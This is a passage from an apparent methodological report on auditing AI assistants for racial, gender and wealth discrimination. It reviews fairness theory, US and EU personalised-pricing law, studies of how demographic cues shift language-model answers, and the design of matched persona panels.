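The same test can rarely detect disparate impact. A Black and a white applicant to Duke Power who both had diplomas, or both lacked them, could have received identical treatment. Likewise, if a Black and a white persona both write in standard English, the audit cannot show that an assistant gives worse answers to people who write in dialect. To find disparate impact, an auditor has to let the groups differ as they actually do, for example by recruiting real users.

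*Statistical discrimination* is a possible motive for disparate treatment. Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, described an employer who has no dislike of any group but cannot observe a worker's ability directly. The employer combines what the worker's test score suggests with the average for the worker's group:

estimate = *λ* × individual signal + (1 − *λ*) × group average

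The weight *λ* runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the individual signal becomes more reliable. Suppose an assistant is guessing how much a user would spend on a flight, and a remark in the chat points to $200. If wealthy users spend $400 on average and others $150, then with *λ* at 0.5 the assistant would guess $300 for a wealthy user and $175 for anyone else. A language model can behave as though it made this calculation, though it may not calculate anything like it.

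An auditor cannot tell such a guess from prejudice by the gap alone, but can learn more by giving both personas the missing fact. If both state a budget of $200, *λ* should be close to 1 and the gap should nearly vanish. If the gap persists, it needs another explanation.

Treating groups differently can be unlawful even when the average difference between them is real. A Los Angeles public utility required women to pay almost 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that this was true but ruled against the utility, because many women do not outlive the average man.

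### The case for adapting to the user

Wealth predicts what people want. A well-paid traveller who types "cheapest flight" may not want one with two changes and a night in an airport to save $60. If a good travel agent knew the client, they would leave that flight out, and the client would be grateful. On this view, ignoring what it knows about a user makes an assistant worse.

Identical answers can also have unequal effects. Three dense paragraphs on tenancy law may help a solicitor but be useless to someone who reads with difficulty. An assistant that gave both of them this text would pass an audit that only checks whether answers match, even though it would leave one of them without help.

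Different prices can benefit buyers too. *Limits on Surveillance Pricing*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, gives the example of a coupon for a product that a customer has not bought for several months. If the coupon works, the shop makes a sale it would have missed and the customer gets something at a price they are willing to pay. Robert Hedges, a former chief data officer of Visa, told a Senate hearing in August 2026 that personalised prices can benefit consumers and society if markets are competitive and information is accurate (Sunil, 2026, *Senators examine AI-driven ‘surveillance pricing’ amid concerns*).

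Hedges's conditions are hard for an assistant to meet, because its users see one shortlist and may not know that a cheaper option exists. The assistant may also be acting on a preference that the average wealthy person has but this traveller doesn't. It could avoid both problems by listing the cheapest flight, then adding that a direct one costs $60 more. The traveller's likely taste for comfort is a good reason to mention the direct flight, but it doesn't justify hiding the cheapest one, which they asked for.

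Differences in results are much easier to defend when the request is open. If two users ask only for "a flight to Chicago", a difference in average fare may reflect good guesses about what each would choose. To call that difference harmful, an auditor needs further evidence, such as a finding that real users shown both lists of flights prefer the one the assistant did not give them.

### Whether race or sex can be switched

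Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, objects to an idea behind paired testing, that a researcher can change a person's race while everything else stays the same. On this account, race is a social category made up partly of where people live, what their parents name them and how others treat them, rather than a separate trait like a blood type. Holding all of these fixed leaves little of race to change, and letting them change means that everything else no longer stays the same.

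Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) extend the argument to sex in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* They argue that features such as choice of university course partly constitute what it means to be a woman or a man in a particular society. Researchers often draw causal diagrams with an arrow from sex to such a feature, treating it as a separate effect of sex. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, nobody can change sex in the diagram and leave the rest intact.

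The objection is also a moral one, because choosing which features to match means taking a view of what discrimination is. An auditor who gives two prospective tenants the same credit score excludes from the comparison any disadvantage that reaches Black tenants through credit scores. That is reasonable if landlords are entitled to use the scores, but matching the personas does not show that they are.

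Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, offer a way round the causal problem. They study the effect of a decision-maker's perception of race, which a researcher can change by changing a name, instead of the effect of race itself. Their approach holds fixed whatever was already settled when the decision-maker first perceived the attribute. For an assistant, that moment is when the cue enters the context. An audit would therefore hold the user's request fixed and count any web search the assistant then runs as part of the effect.

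*Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) treats race as a collection of elements, such as skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and ancestry, some of which a researcher can vary. An audit that changes only a persona's name tests one element. Even if it finds no difference, a change of dialect might still alter the assistant's answers.

These replies support a narrower claim than "race caused the difference". If an auditor sends identical requests many times and changes only the name, a reliable difference in the answers shows that the name caused it. Kohler-Hausmann and Hu's argument does not undermine that finding. To describe the difference as a response to race, the auditor also needs evidence that the name suggests race, and not only class or age. To call it discrimination, the auditor needs one of the standards above, because the experiment cannot show why the difference is wrong.

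### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) turned the idea of switching an attribute into a formal definition in *Counterfactual Fairness*. Let *A* be the protected attribute, *X* everything else that the system observes, *U* the background factors that *A* does not cause, and *Ŷ* the system's decision. The decision is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome *y* and every alternative value *a*′ of the attribute,

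P(*Ŷ*₍A←a₎(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*₍A←a′₎(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

The left side is the probability of the outcome for a person as they are. The right side is the probability for the same person if their attribute had been different from the start, with everything the attribute influences changed to match.

"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of a car insurer that charges more for red cars. In the example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If a member of that group had belonged to a different group, they might have bought a blue car and paid less, so the insurer's price is not counterfactually fair.

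A cue swap would miss this because it changes the signal of race without changing anything that race has already influenced. The auditor would send two customers with different names and identical red cars, and both would get the same price.

A paired-persona audit can also flag a fair system as discriminatory. Suppose a score for liking red cars is *X* = *U* + *αA*, where *U* is aggressiveness, *α* is the extra liking found in the group, and *A* is 1 for members and 0 for others. An insurer that prices on *X* − *αA* prices on *U* alone, which is counterfactually fair. But if the auditor changes *A* and keeps *X* fixed, the price moves by *α*, and the correction looks like discrimination.

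An auditor would need a causal model of how race shapes a user's schooling, neighbourhood, spelling and chat history to test the full definition of counterfactual fairness. No such model is widely accepted, and Kohler-Hausmann and Hu argue that race can't be separated from those things. Auditors who swap a cue should therefore report the effect of the cue and not call the result a test of counterfactual fairness.

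### American law on personalised prices

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025 (Kelley Drye, *New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Law Takes Effect*). It allows personalised prices but requires the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" beside them. The act sets a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation and exempts insurers and many financial institutions (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A*). A federal court upheld it against a free-speech challenge, and an appeal was awaiting review in April 2026 (*Surveillance Pricing*, a 2026 legal overview).

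Washington Post subscribers learned from the notice that the newspaper was using an algorithm to set their prices, as Novak (2026) recounts in *What's the Difference Between Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing?* But the notice does not have to disclose which data the seller used or whether the price went up, so an auditor still has to find out who pays more.

The act covers businesses that set prices, so it does not seem to cover an assistant that moves expensive flights up a list without changing their fares. Most of the newer laws have the same limit. *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026), a review by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), counts more than 100 state and federal bills on data-driven pricing in 2026 and compares three that became law.

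| State | Who it covers | What it forbids | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Large food shops and grocery-delivery services | Using personal data to charge someone more for untaxed food | October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and food-delivery services | Setting customised prices from personal data, with exceptions for openly posted discounts | February 2027 |
| New Jersey | Anyone selling groceries or household goods such as cleaning products | Using personal data in an algorithm to vary prices up or down, with narrower exceptions | August 2027 |

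Another clause in Maryland's law comes closer to covering steering. It bars the businesses subject to the law from using data about a protected characteristic to offer or advertise goods in a way that denies a customer an advantage others get. The clause could apply if a grocery-delivery service hid its best offers from customers it took to be Black, even though no price had changed.

New York's legislature passed a much broader ban, the One Fair Price Act, in June 2026. It would forbid prices based on data traceable to a person or device, such as income or browsing history, but allow loyalty schemes and discounts for groups such as teachers (Godoy, 2026, *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data*). The state's Business Council argues that the wording would also block some personal discounts, but the Attorney General's office disputes this (Clark, 2026, *Tish James vs. The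 Business Council on surveillance pricing*). On 1 December, the Business Council was still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill (Bolt, 2026, *NYS Surveillance Pricing bill could limit discounts; Business Council urges veto*). New York City's council had passed its own ban on 12 November, with fines of up to $1,000 per transaction (Kim, 2026, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*).

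Other attempts failed. ICSC, a trade group for retail property, reports that Colorado's governor vetoed a bill on 2 June. A Californian bill passed both houses but missed the deadline for a final vote, according to Gizmodo's *California’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom’s Desk*. Congress could also override some state rules. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to pre-empt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens".

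Federal evidence on surveillance pricing is thinner than the number of bills suggests. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff published early findings in the *Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study* (2025). The agency's announcement listed location, demographics, mouse movements and abandoned shopping baskets among the data that retailers can use to tailor prices. The staff illustrated this only with hypothetical cases, according to *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025), a commentary by the law firm BCLP. In one case, which texfash's *Data Abuse* (2025) relays, a company profiles a shopper as a new parent and shows them more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of results. This is steering, which a law about setting prices would probably not cover. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson dissented from the release and pointed out that the staff had yet to establish definite effects on prices.

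At the Senate hearing of 4 August 2026, Senator Josh Hawley said that Lyft had charged 55 riders in Missouri 29 different prices for the same route at the same time. Like the Instacart results, this example shows that prices varied, but not that they depended on anything about the riders.

### Civil-rights law and the European rules

American civil-rights laws cover particular attributes in particular transactions, and some prohibit steering. Under the Fair Housing Act, an estate agent may not guide buyers towards or away from a neighbourhood because of race, even if each house costs everyone the same. An assistant that suggests different areas to a Black user and a white user with the same budget and wishes is doing something very similar, although it is uncertain whether the act applies to assistants.

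Section 1981, a statute from 1866 that applies to ordinary purchases, gives people of every race the same right to make contracts. In a 2020 case against the cable company Comcast, the Supreme Court required plaintiffs under this law to show that they would not have suffered the loss but for their race. A matched pair tests something close to this but-for condition. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers more attributes, including sex, age, marital status and income from public assistance.

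In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact low priority, and that November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to stop recognising it under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Neither step permits disparate treatment, which paired audits measure.

European Union law forbids discrimination by race or ethnic origin, and by sex, in the supply of goods and services. It defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably than another person would be treated in a comparable situation, a comparison that closely resembles a matched pair. Indirect discrimination roughly corresponds to disparate impact. In the 2011 *Test-Achats* case, the EU's highest court struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums, even where statistics supported the difference.

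EU law contains no general ban on charging wealthy people more. Since May 2022, online traders have had to tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price, but not how they did it. The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. This ban might cover an assistant that pushed people in debt towards ruinous loans, but it would hardly cover one that led users to pay slightly more for a flight.

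## Building matched personas and choosing how to signal an attribute

After deciding which differences count, an auditor must choose how to let the assistant know who is asking. To test for race, the auditor could write "I am a Black man" in the chat, name the account Tyrone, or phrase the request in African American English. Researchers usually pick one cue and report the result as the model's response to race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of cue on 14.8 million prompts and found that changing the cue could change which race a model favoured.

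### Five kinds of cue

Many of the prompts are health questions adapted from a set that Kearney and colleagues compiled. One begins "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days" and asks whether to see a doctor. The right answer does not depend on the user's race, so an auditor can add any racial cue to the question and check whether the answer changes.

The most direct way to signal an attribute is to state it. Tonneau and colleagues put the line "[MEMORY: User is a Black male]" above the question. Because the line adds only a few words, little besides race and gender could explain a different answer. But few people state their race before asking about weight loss. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues also suggest in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) that a model may treat the statement as a sign that the user wants a tailored answer.

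A name is a more natural signal, since ChatGPT has access to the name on an account. The line above the question becomes "[MEMORY: User name is Tyrone]". But names can also suggest a religion or a country of origin. One of the lists Tonneau and colleagues used includes Boruch and Yitzchok among its white men and Mamadou among its Black men.

Dialect changes the wording of the request itself, as in "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days". Many people write to assistants in dialect, but some Black Americans don't speak African American English and some of its speakers aren't Black. Dialect also changes how formal a request sounds. Careless translation can produce a caricature, so Tonneau and colleagues had a native speaker check all 546 phrases that GPT-5 nano had translated, and the speaker corrected two. The translations also replaced some place names with nicknames, such as "Chi-Town"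 for Chicago, which an auditor testing flight searches might want to avoid.

A past conversation can signal a user's attribute without stating it. Researchers take real chats from people whose race they know and place them before the test question. In one example, a Black man had asked about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric power. Weeber and colleagues consider human conversations the most realistic cue they tested, because every request after the first in a chat follows earlier messages. Such conversations are also the hardest cue to match across personas. In the study by Tonneau and colleagues, adding a past conversation lengthened the average prompt from 42 words to between 182 and 288, and the model might respond to the conversation's topic, such as the Cadillac, rather than the user's race.

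Of the ways to signal an attribute, stored memory is the closest to how a personalised assistant works. A bracketed line typed into a prompt only imitates it. In a real product, the auditor mentions a fact in an earlier chat, such as "I'm saving for my daughter's wedding", and the assistant writes its own note. The note might leave out the wedding or add that the user is on a tight budget. The two personas may then no longer match, so the auditor should compare their stored notes as far as the product shows them.

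### Names also signal class

Long before AI assistants existed, audits of employers faced the problem that a name can signal more than race. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) asked 7,881 people in the United States which race they associated with names chosen from New York birth records, which show the mother's race and education. About 92% of boys named DaQuan and of boys named Jabari had Black mothers, but only 13% of the DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared with 57% of the Jabaris'.

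People were more likely to recognise Black names as Black when the names came from less educated families. They identified 92% of names from the quarter with the least educated mothers, but only 60% from the quarter with the most educated. Surnames also affected recognition. Across all the Black first names, it was 83% with a surname such as Washington and 67% with one such as Becker.

The most recognisably Black names tend to be associated with poverty, so any gap an auditor finds using them might be a response to class. Choosing names from educated families reduces that problem, but more recipients will miss the racial signal, and the audit may fail to detect a real gap. Gaddis suspects that this has happened in hiring research. Of three résumé studies with similar designs, the one that combined ordinary first names with typically Black surnames found no racial discrimination.

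Stating a persona's education only partly offsets the social class that its name signals. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports five surveys of 11,530 people, who on average assumed that people with Black names had less education and lower incomes than people with white names. In one survey, the researchers stated each person's degree. Respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower social class, though the difference was much smaller when the degree came from an Ivy League university.

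These are human perceptions, and a language model may associate the same names with different attributes. The remedy is still to use several names from different social backgrounds and to vary class separately from race.

### How much the choice of cue matters

Tonneau and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Besides the health questions, they asked what starting salary to request for a job and whether an employer or other party had broken the law. They wrote the questions so that neither race nor gender should affect the answer, and required a yes, a no or a single number in reply.

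They first measured how far each cue moved the answer to each question:

shift = average answer with the cue − average answer without any cue

The researchers then correlated the shifts across questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues for the same group raised and lowered the answers to the same questions in the same proportions.

| Cues compared, for the same race | Average correlation | What it implies for an audit |
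|---|---|---|
| Two different lists of names | 0.99 | A second list hardly tests whether the result depends on the cue. |
| Two collections of past conversations | 0.92 | A second collection adds a little more. |
| Names and explicit statements | 0.84 | These can partly stand in for each other. |
| Past conversations and other kinds of cue | about 0.7 | Results from names may not hold for users with a history. |
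| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 | An audit without dialect misses much of what dialect does. |

Shifts in answers for Black and white personas had a correlation of 0.98 when both personas had the same kind of cue, while shifts for the same race under different kinds of cue had a correlation of only 0.66. Adding any name changed the answers more than switching from a white name to a Black one. If an auditor compares a persona named Tyrone with one that has no name, most of the difference may come from the presence of a name. Both sides of a matched pair therefore need the same kind of cue.

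Dialect is hard to use in matched personas. Tonneau and colleagues compared African American English with standard English, which does not mark a user as white the way a name like Hunter does. They considered using a dialect associated with white speakers, but it would also have signalled region or class. An auditor could add a third version in casual standard English to test whether informality alone produces the same change in the assistant's responses.

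High correlations can coexist with opposite conclusions about discrimination, because the gap between races is small compared with the shifts that both races share. The researchers calculated the ratio of Black to white outcomes for every cue in each of nine combinations of model and task. In eight of the nine, outcomes favoured Black users under at least one cue and white users under another, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two ratios did not overlap. The same was true for gender in eight of the nine combinations.

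For GPT-5.2's legal advice, the ratio ranged from 0.96 to 1.02 depending on the cue. Two auditors using different cues could therefore have disagreed about whether the model was less or more likely to tell Black users the law was on their side. The gaps were modest, with racial ratios between 0.92 and 1.08 across all tasks and models.

Tonneau and colleagues estimated how often a single cue would mislead by comparing its conclusion with the one supported by most cues in each combination. The single cue's conclusion differed from the majority's in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Some of these differences were reversals, and in others the cue showed a gap where most showed none, or no gap where most showed one. Dialect differed from the majority in six of the nine combinations for race and past conversations in five, but names rarely did. The majority is an imperfect reference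 because the three lists of names were counted separately but gave almost identical results, which made names more likely to match it.

An auditor who can use only two cues should therefore combine a name with dialect or a past conversation rather than use two lists of names. Tonneau and colleagues also recommend reporting each cue's result separately, along with the range. An average over cues can be close to zero when two of them produce large gaps in opposite directions.

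### A parallel study

Weeber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with seven models, including GPT-4o mini and several versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They combined 1,666 questions with ten personas, each defined by one gender, race or age, and collected 10.5 million answers. They signalled the attribute with a name or an explicit statement, placed in the user's message or the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the chat begins). As a further signal, they used past conversations, some written by people and some by language models.

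Their correlations between cues, at 0.91 to 0.96, are weak evidence that two cues reveal the same gap between groups, because they correlated the answers themselves, while Tonneau and colleagues correlated the shifts. If one question describes chest pain and another a mild cold, a model will send the first user to a doctor much more often under every cue, and this alone produces a high correlation.

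Weeber and colleagues tested 24 combinations of task and attribute for statistically significant differences between personas. Explicit statements in the user's message produced differences in 20 of them, past conversations written by people in nine, and names in the system prompt in only one. In seven of those nine combinations, no other cue produced exactly the same differences as the human-written conversations.

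Both studies found that explicit statements separate groups more than names do, and that an audit with one cue is unreliable. Weeber and colleagues warn that explicit statements may exaggerate how much an assistant personalises in ordinary use. They did not test dialect, so only Tonneau and colleagues provide evidence that it gives such different results from the other cues. Neither study shows which cue gives the "true" gap, and if real users reveal their race in several ways, they may experience different gaps.

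### Checking that the assistant received the cue

If an audit finds no difference between personas, the assistant may not have inferred the attribute from the cue, just as shopping sites may not have detected that a persona was meant to be affluent. With an assistant, the auditor can check by asking what it inferred about the user.

Tonneau and colleagues gave each model the same prompts again and asked whether the user was Black, white or of unknown race. The table shows how often each model classified the user as Black when the prompt contained a cue for a Black user.

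| Cue | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Name, across three lists | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Past conversation, across two collections | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

These models often failed to identify names as Black even when people readily do. An audit of OLMo 2 that used only names could not show that the model treats Black and white users equally, since there is no sign that it associated the names with race. The choice of name list also mattered more here than for the correlations. GPT-5.2 identified 36% of users as Black with one list and 9% with another.

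On a live assistant, the auditor should run this check on duplicate accounts, because the assistant could store a question about the user's race in its memory and treat it as a new cue. The auditor also needs to ask the question about personas with no cue. If the assistant classifies 10% of those personas as Black, a rate of 12% for a Black name is hardly evidence that the name affected the classification.

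A persona can fail this check and still get different answers. OLMo 2 never classified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect produced larger racial gaps in its answers than in those of any other model in the study. It suggested salaries about 8% lower when the same request was written in African American English. A Black user who writes that way gets the lower figure whether or not the model has associated the dialect with race. The auditor can report that dialect lowered the suggested salary but needs other evidence to call this a response to race.

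Tonneau and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with a regression. For each model and task, they estimated

answer = question effect + *β*₁ × inferred race + *β*₂ × cued race + *β*₃ × reading grade

The question effect removes differences between questions, such as the usual pay for the job. Inferred race is the model's classification of the user, and cued race is the race the researchers intended to signal. Reading grade is the Flesch–Kincaid score, which uses sentence and word length to estimate the US school grade needed to read a text.

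Reading grade predicted the answer in all nine combinations of model and task, and inferred race did so in seven. Where inferred race mattered, it had a larger effect than cued race. For example, GPT-5.2 suggested salaries $1,239 higher when it had classified the user as Black rather than white, while cued race added only $238.

Each additional reading grade lowered GPT-5.2's suggested salary by $254. Past conversations raised the reading grade by about five, which at that rate would lower the salary by roughly $1,270. An auditor who gave one persona a much more complex chat history could create a difference as large as the one associated with race. Matched histories therefore need to be similar in length, vocabulary and topics.

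The regression cannot show why the answers changed. The models mostly inferred that a user was Black from explicit statements, so the coefficient on inferred race also reflects anything else distinctive about stating one's race outright. The measured features explain only a small part of the variation in answers. Auditors can most safely use the regression to find features that were not matched across personas.

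### Attributes the assistant fills in by itself

A persona with no cue may not be a neutral control. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, found that models often assign attributes to users who have revealed nothing. They gave 18 models 212 ordinary questions with no demographic information and asked them to infer the author's gender, race, class, location and education. The right response was to decline. For "What should I know before going on a cruise?", one model described a white, well-educated, high-income woman living in a city.

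Grok 4, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. When models guessed, they usually chose male, white, urban and highly educated. The prompt invited them to speculate, so guesses were probably more common than they would be in a normal chat.

The researchers therefore checked whether the guesses were related to ordinary answers. They had three models answer each question without a stated gender, then as if for a man and as if for a woman. The first answer was slightly closer in meaning to the version for the gender the model had guessed. For users GPT-4.1 mini took to be men, the average distance was 0.93 to the male version and 0.96 to the female one. This small difference is consistent with the guess shaping the answer, but the wording of the question could have influenced both the guess and the answer.

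Different models can interpret a blank persona differently. In tests by Tonneau and colleagues, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 classified nearly everyone as white when given no cue, while GPT-5.2 usually chose "unknown". If adding a Black name changes an assistant's response but adding a white name doesn't, the assistant may have been treating the blank persona as white. An audit can use a blank persona to reveal such defaults, but it still needs both personas in the matched pair.

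Assistants also add details to the profiles that auditors give them. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users and asked for personalised writing, such as a gift recommendation or a description of the user's apartment. A separate model judged 143,616 claims about these users. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims lacked adequate support in the three facts. The rate also varied by task, from 27% for birthday gifts to 58% for apartment descriptions, which are hard to write without inventing details.

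On average, 10.5% of claims were stereotypes, such as a minimalist apartment for a software engineer, and 31.1% had no basis. In an audit, stereotypes can shift all the personas from one group in the same direction and produce a gap. Baseless claims can make two accounts with the same history differ, which adds noise and could look like a gap if the auditor has only one account on each side.

Stored memory may preserve such inventions. In a small trial, Sun and colleagues had models keep a profile of each of two users over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew to an average of 125 inferred attributes, and it removed very few. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" for a user who later described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun". The researchers had instructed the models to retain earlier attributes, so a commercial product might accumulate fewer. Auditors can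 limit the problem by keeping persona histories short and building several accounts for each persona.

The same study gives a reason for caution about cue checks, because some models assess their own claims much more strictly than others. Qwen3-8B labelled 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge put the figure at 49%. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 58% and 43%. The study covered 12 models, so the relationship between the two measures is uncertain. If one assistant responds that it cannot tell a user's race and another guesses, the auditor should not conclude that the first is less affected by race.

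### When matched pairs mislead

The economists Heckman and Siegelman argued in 1993 that even perfectly matched applicants can produce false evidence of discrimination. Neumark explains their argument and offers a way to correct for the problem in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*.

Suppose an employer interviews everyone whose overall quality seems likely to pass a cut-off. The résumé shows part of that quality, and the employer has to guess the rest. Suppose the unseen part has the same average in two groups but varies more in one. If everyone's résumé is slightly too weak, applicants from the more varied group are more likely to pass, because more of them have an unseen part good enough to make up the difference. If everyone's résumé is strong, they are less likely to pass, because more of them have an unseen part bad enough to rule them out.

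In Neumark's model, the chance of an interview is

P(interview) = Φ((*q* − *c* + *γ*) / *σ*)

Here *q* is the quality of the résumé, *c* is the cut-off and *σ* is the spread of the unseen part. *γ* is zero if the employer does not discriminate and negative if the employer marks the group down. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution.

With *γ* at zero and résumés one unit below the cut-off, a group with a spread of 1.5 would get interviews 25% of the time, compared with 16% for a group with a spread of 1. With résumés one unit above the cut-off, the figures would be 75% and 84%. The employer applies the same cut-off to everyone, but the audit would show discrimination against one group or the other depending on which résumés the researcher wrote.

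Neumark's correction uses résumés of different quality. A better résumé raises the chance of an interview less in the group with the wider spread, because the unseen part matters more there. The researcher compares the effect of résumé quality in the two groups to find the ratio of their spreads, and can then estimate *γ*. The method assumes that each qualification is worth the same in both groups and that the unseen part follows a normal distribution.

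The correction strengthens the evidence of discrimination when applied to Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés. Neumark estimated that the spread was 26% to 37% wider for Black applicants, though the difference was not statistically significant. After allowing for this difference, the penalty for a Black name was equivalent to a callback rate 7 to 9 percentage points lower, compared with 3 points in the raw data.

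The argument applies to an assistant when the outcome depends on a cut-off, such as whether it tells a user to see a doctor or includes an expensive plan in a shortlist. Suppose a model behaves as though unstated health varies more among older users than younger ones. It might send older users to a doctor more often for mild symptoms and less often for severe ones. An audit that used only mild symptoms would correctly show that the age cue changed those answers, but the auditors would be wrong to conclude that the assistant is generally more cautious with older people.

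The problem is smaller when the assistant gives a number, such as a salary or a price estimate, because no cut-off turns a difference in spread into a difference in the average. For yes-or-no outcomes, an auditor should vary the severity of the symptom or the size of the price difference and check whether the gap between personas remains. The full correction is harder to interpret for an assistant than for an employer, because randomness in the assistant's wording also adds to the spread.

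### A worked panel of personas

The flight from Denver to Chicago shows how these precautions work together. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether race or wealth affects the average fare an assistant recommends when users ask for the cheapest flight. In a *factorial* design, the auditor combines every version of one attribute with every version of the other to measure the effect of each separately. The panel below has three cues for each attribute.

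| Attribute | Cue | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Name on the account | Jabari or Tremayne Washington | Jake or Hunter Becker |
| Race | Dialect | "I been looking for the cheapest flight" | "I have been looking for the cheapest flight" |
| Race | Statement in an earlier chat | "I'm a Black man looking for a running podcast" | "I'm a white man looking for a running podcast" |
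| Wealth | Standing instructions | "I earn $240,000 a year" | "I earn $24,000 a year" |
| Wealth | Earlier chat | "How should I invest my $30,000 bonus?" | "How should I stretch my $300 refund?" |
| Wealth | Connected inbox | A quarterly investment statement | An overdue electricity bill |

Each persona has one cue for race and one for wealth. Combining two races, three race cues, two levels of wealth and three wealth cues gives 36 personas. One might be called Jabari Washington and have an investment statement in the inbox. The race test compares this persona with Jake Becker, who has the same statement, and the wealth test compares it with another Jabari Washington, who has an electricity bill instead.

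Personas whose cue is not a name still need a name for the account. Anthony would work, because both Black and white mothers in Gaddis's New York records often chose it. All the personas are men, so that gender does not vary with race.

Every persona also gets neutral *fillers*, ordinary earlier chats that make the account look used without suggesting either attribute. In them, the user might ask how to remove a coffee stain, convert a recipe to metric units or fix a spreadsheet formula. Personas that use dialect to signal race need the same fillers in the matching dialect, since someone who changed dialect only to book a flight would look odd. A native speaker of the dialect should check these fillers and the request.

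Two sets of fillers bring the panel to 72 personas and guard against a result that depends on one old chat. The auditor can use Jabari and Jake with the first set, and Tremayne and Hunter with the second, so both personas in each matched pair have the same fillers. Two more personas have only the fillers. Before the audit, the auditor runs the cue check on copies of all the accounts and replaces any filler that makes the assistant more likely to guess a particular race or income.

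The request should also vary, to address Heckman and Siegelman's objection. The auditor could choose one travel date on which a direct flight costs $20 more than the cheapest option and another on which it costs $150 more. Each of the 72 personas asks about both dates, making 144 combinations. Each race cue then has 24 combinations on each side, with the same mix of wealth cues, fillers and dates.

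The panel can help separate race from class. If Jabari gets cheaper recommendations than Jake when only an email signals wealth, but the same ones when both state their income, the assistant was probably using the name to guess at income.

The results might also differ by cue. Suppose the average fare for Black personas is $12 lower than for white personas when the cue is a name, $4 lower when it is an explicit statement and $9 higher when it is dialect. The average across the three cues is about $2 lower, which hides the larger gaps and the reversal with dialect.

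## Reaching the product that people use

After building the personas, an auditor has to decide where to send their requests. Gemini, for example, is available both in the app that travellers use and through an API, which lets programs send requests to the model directly. The API is cheaper and easier to test, but it usually lacks the app's memory and built-in instructions, so its answers may differ from the ones users get.

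### Four ways in

In the simplest audit, the auditor calls the API and pastes a description of the user above each request. The auditor can also open *sock puppets*, which are accounts in the real product filled with a persona's history. In a *field audit*, real users send the request from their own accounts. The provider can also share data or run an experiment for the auditor.

| Route | What the auditor controls | What it misses | Cost | Typical failure |
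|---|---|---|---|---|
| API calls with a pasted profile | The whole prompt and often the exact model version | The app's memory, instructions, search and filters | Low, since a script can send thousands of requests | The audit finds a gap that app users never experience, or misses one that they do |
| Sock-puppet accounts | Each account's history, settings and timing | The long and varied histories of real users | Weeks of preparation, subscriptions and often copying by hand | The provider blocks accounts, or the histories of the two personas drift apart |
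| Field audit | The wording of the request and who takes part | The cause of a difference, since users differ in many ways | Pay for every participant, which limits the number of questions | People drop out or ignore instructions |
| Provider's data or access | Potentially everything, including random changes to real accounts | Whatever the provider withholds | Little computing but long negotiations | The provider narrows the question or ends the access |

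Only a provider can switch off memory for a random half of its users and compare the answers. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) consider a company's own randomised experiments the strongest evidence of cause, but add that these are rare and happen only when the company chooses. X and Meta have both run such experiments on their news feeds.

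The other routes can partly make up for each other's weaknesses. An auditor can combine real users with scripted accounts, as Hannak and colleagues did. The auditor can also use the API first to find out cheaply which requests and cues are worth testing in the app.

### What real users get

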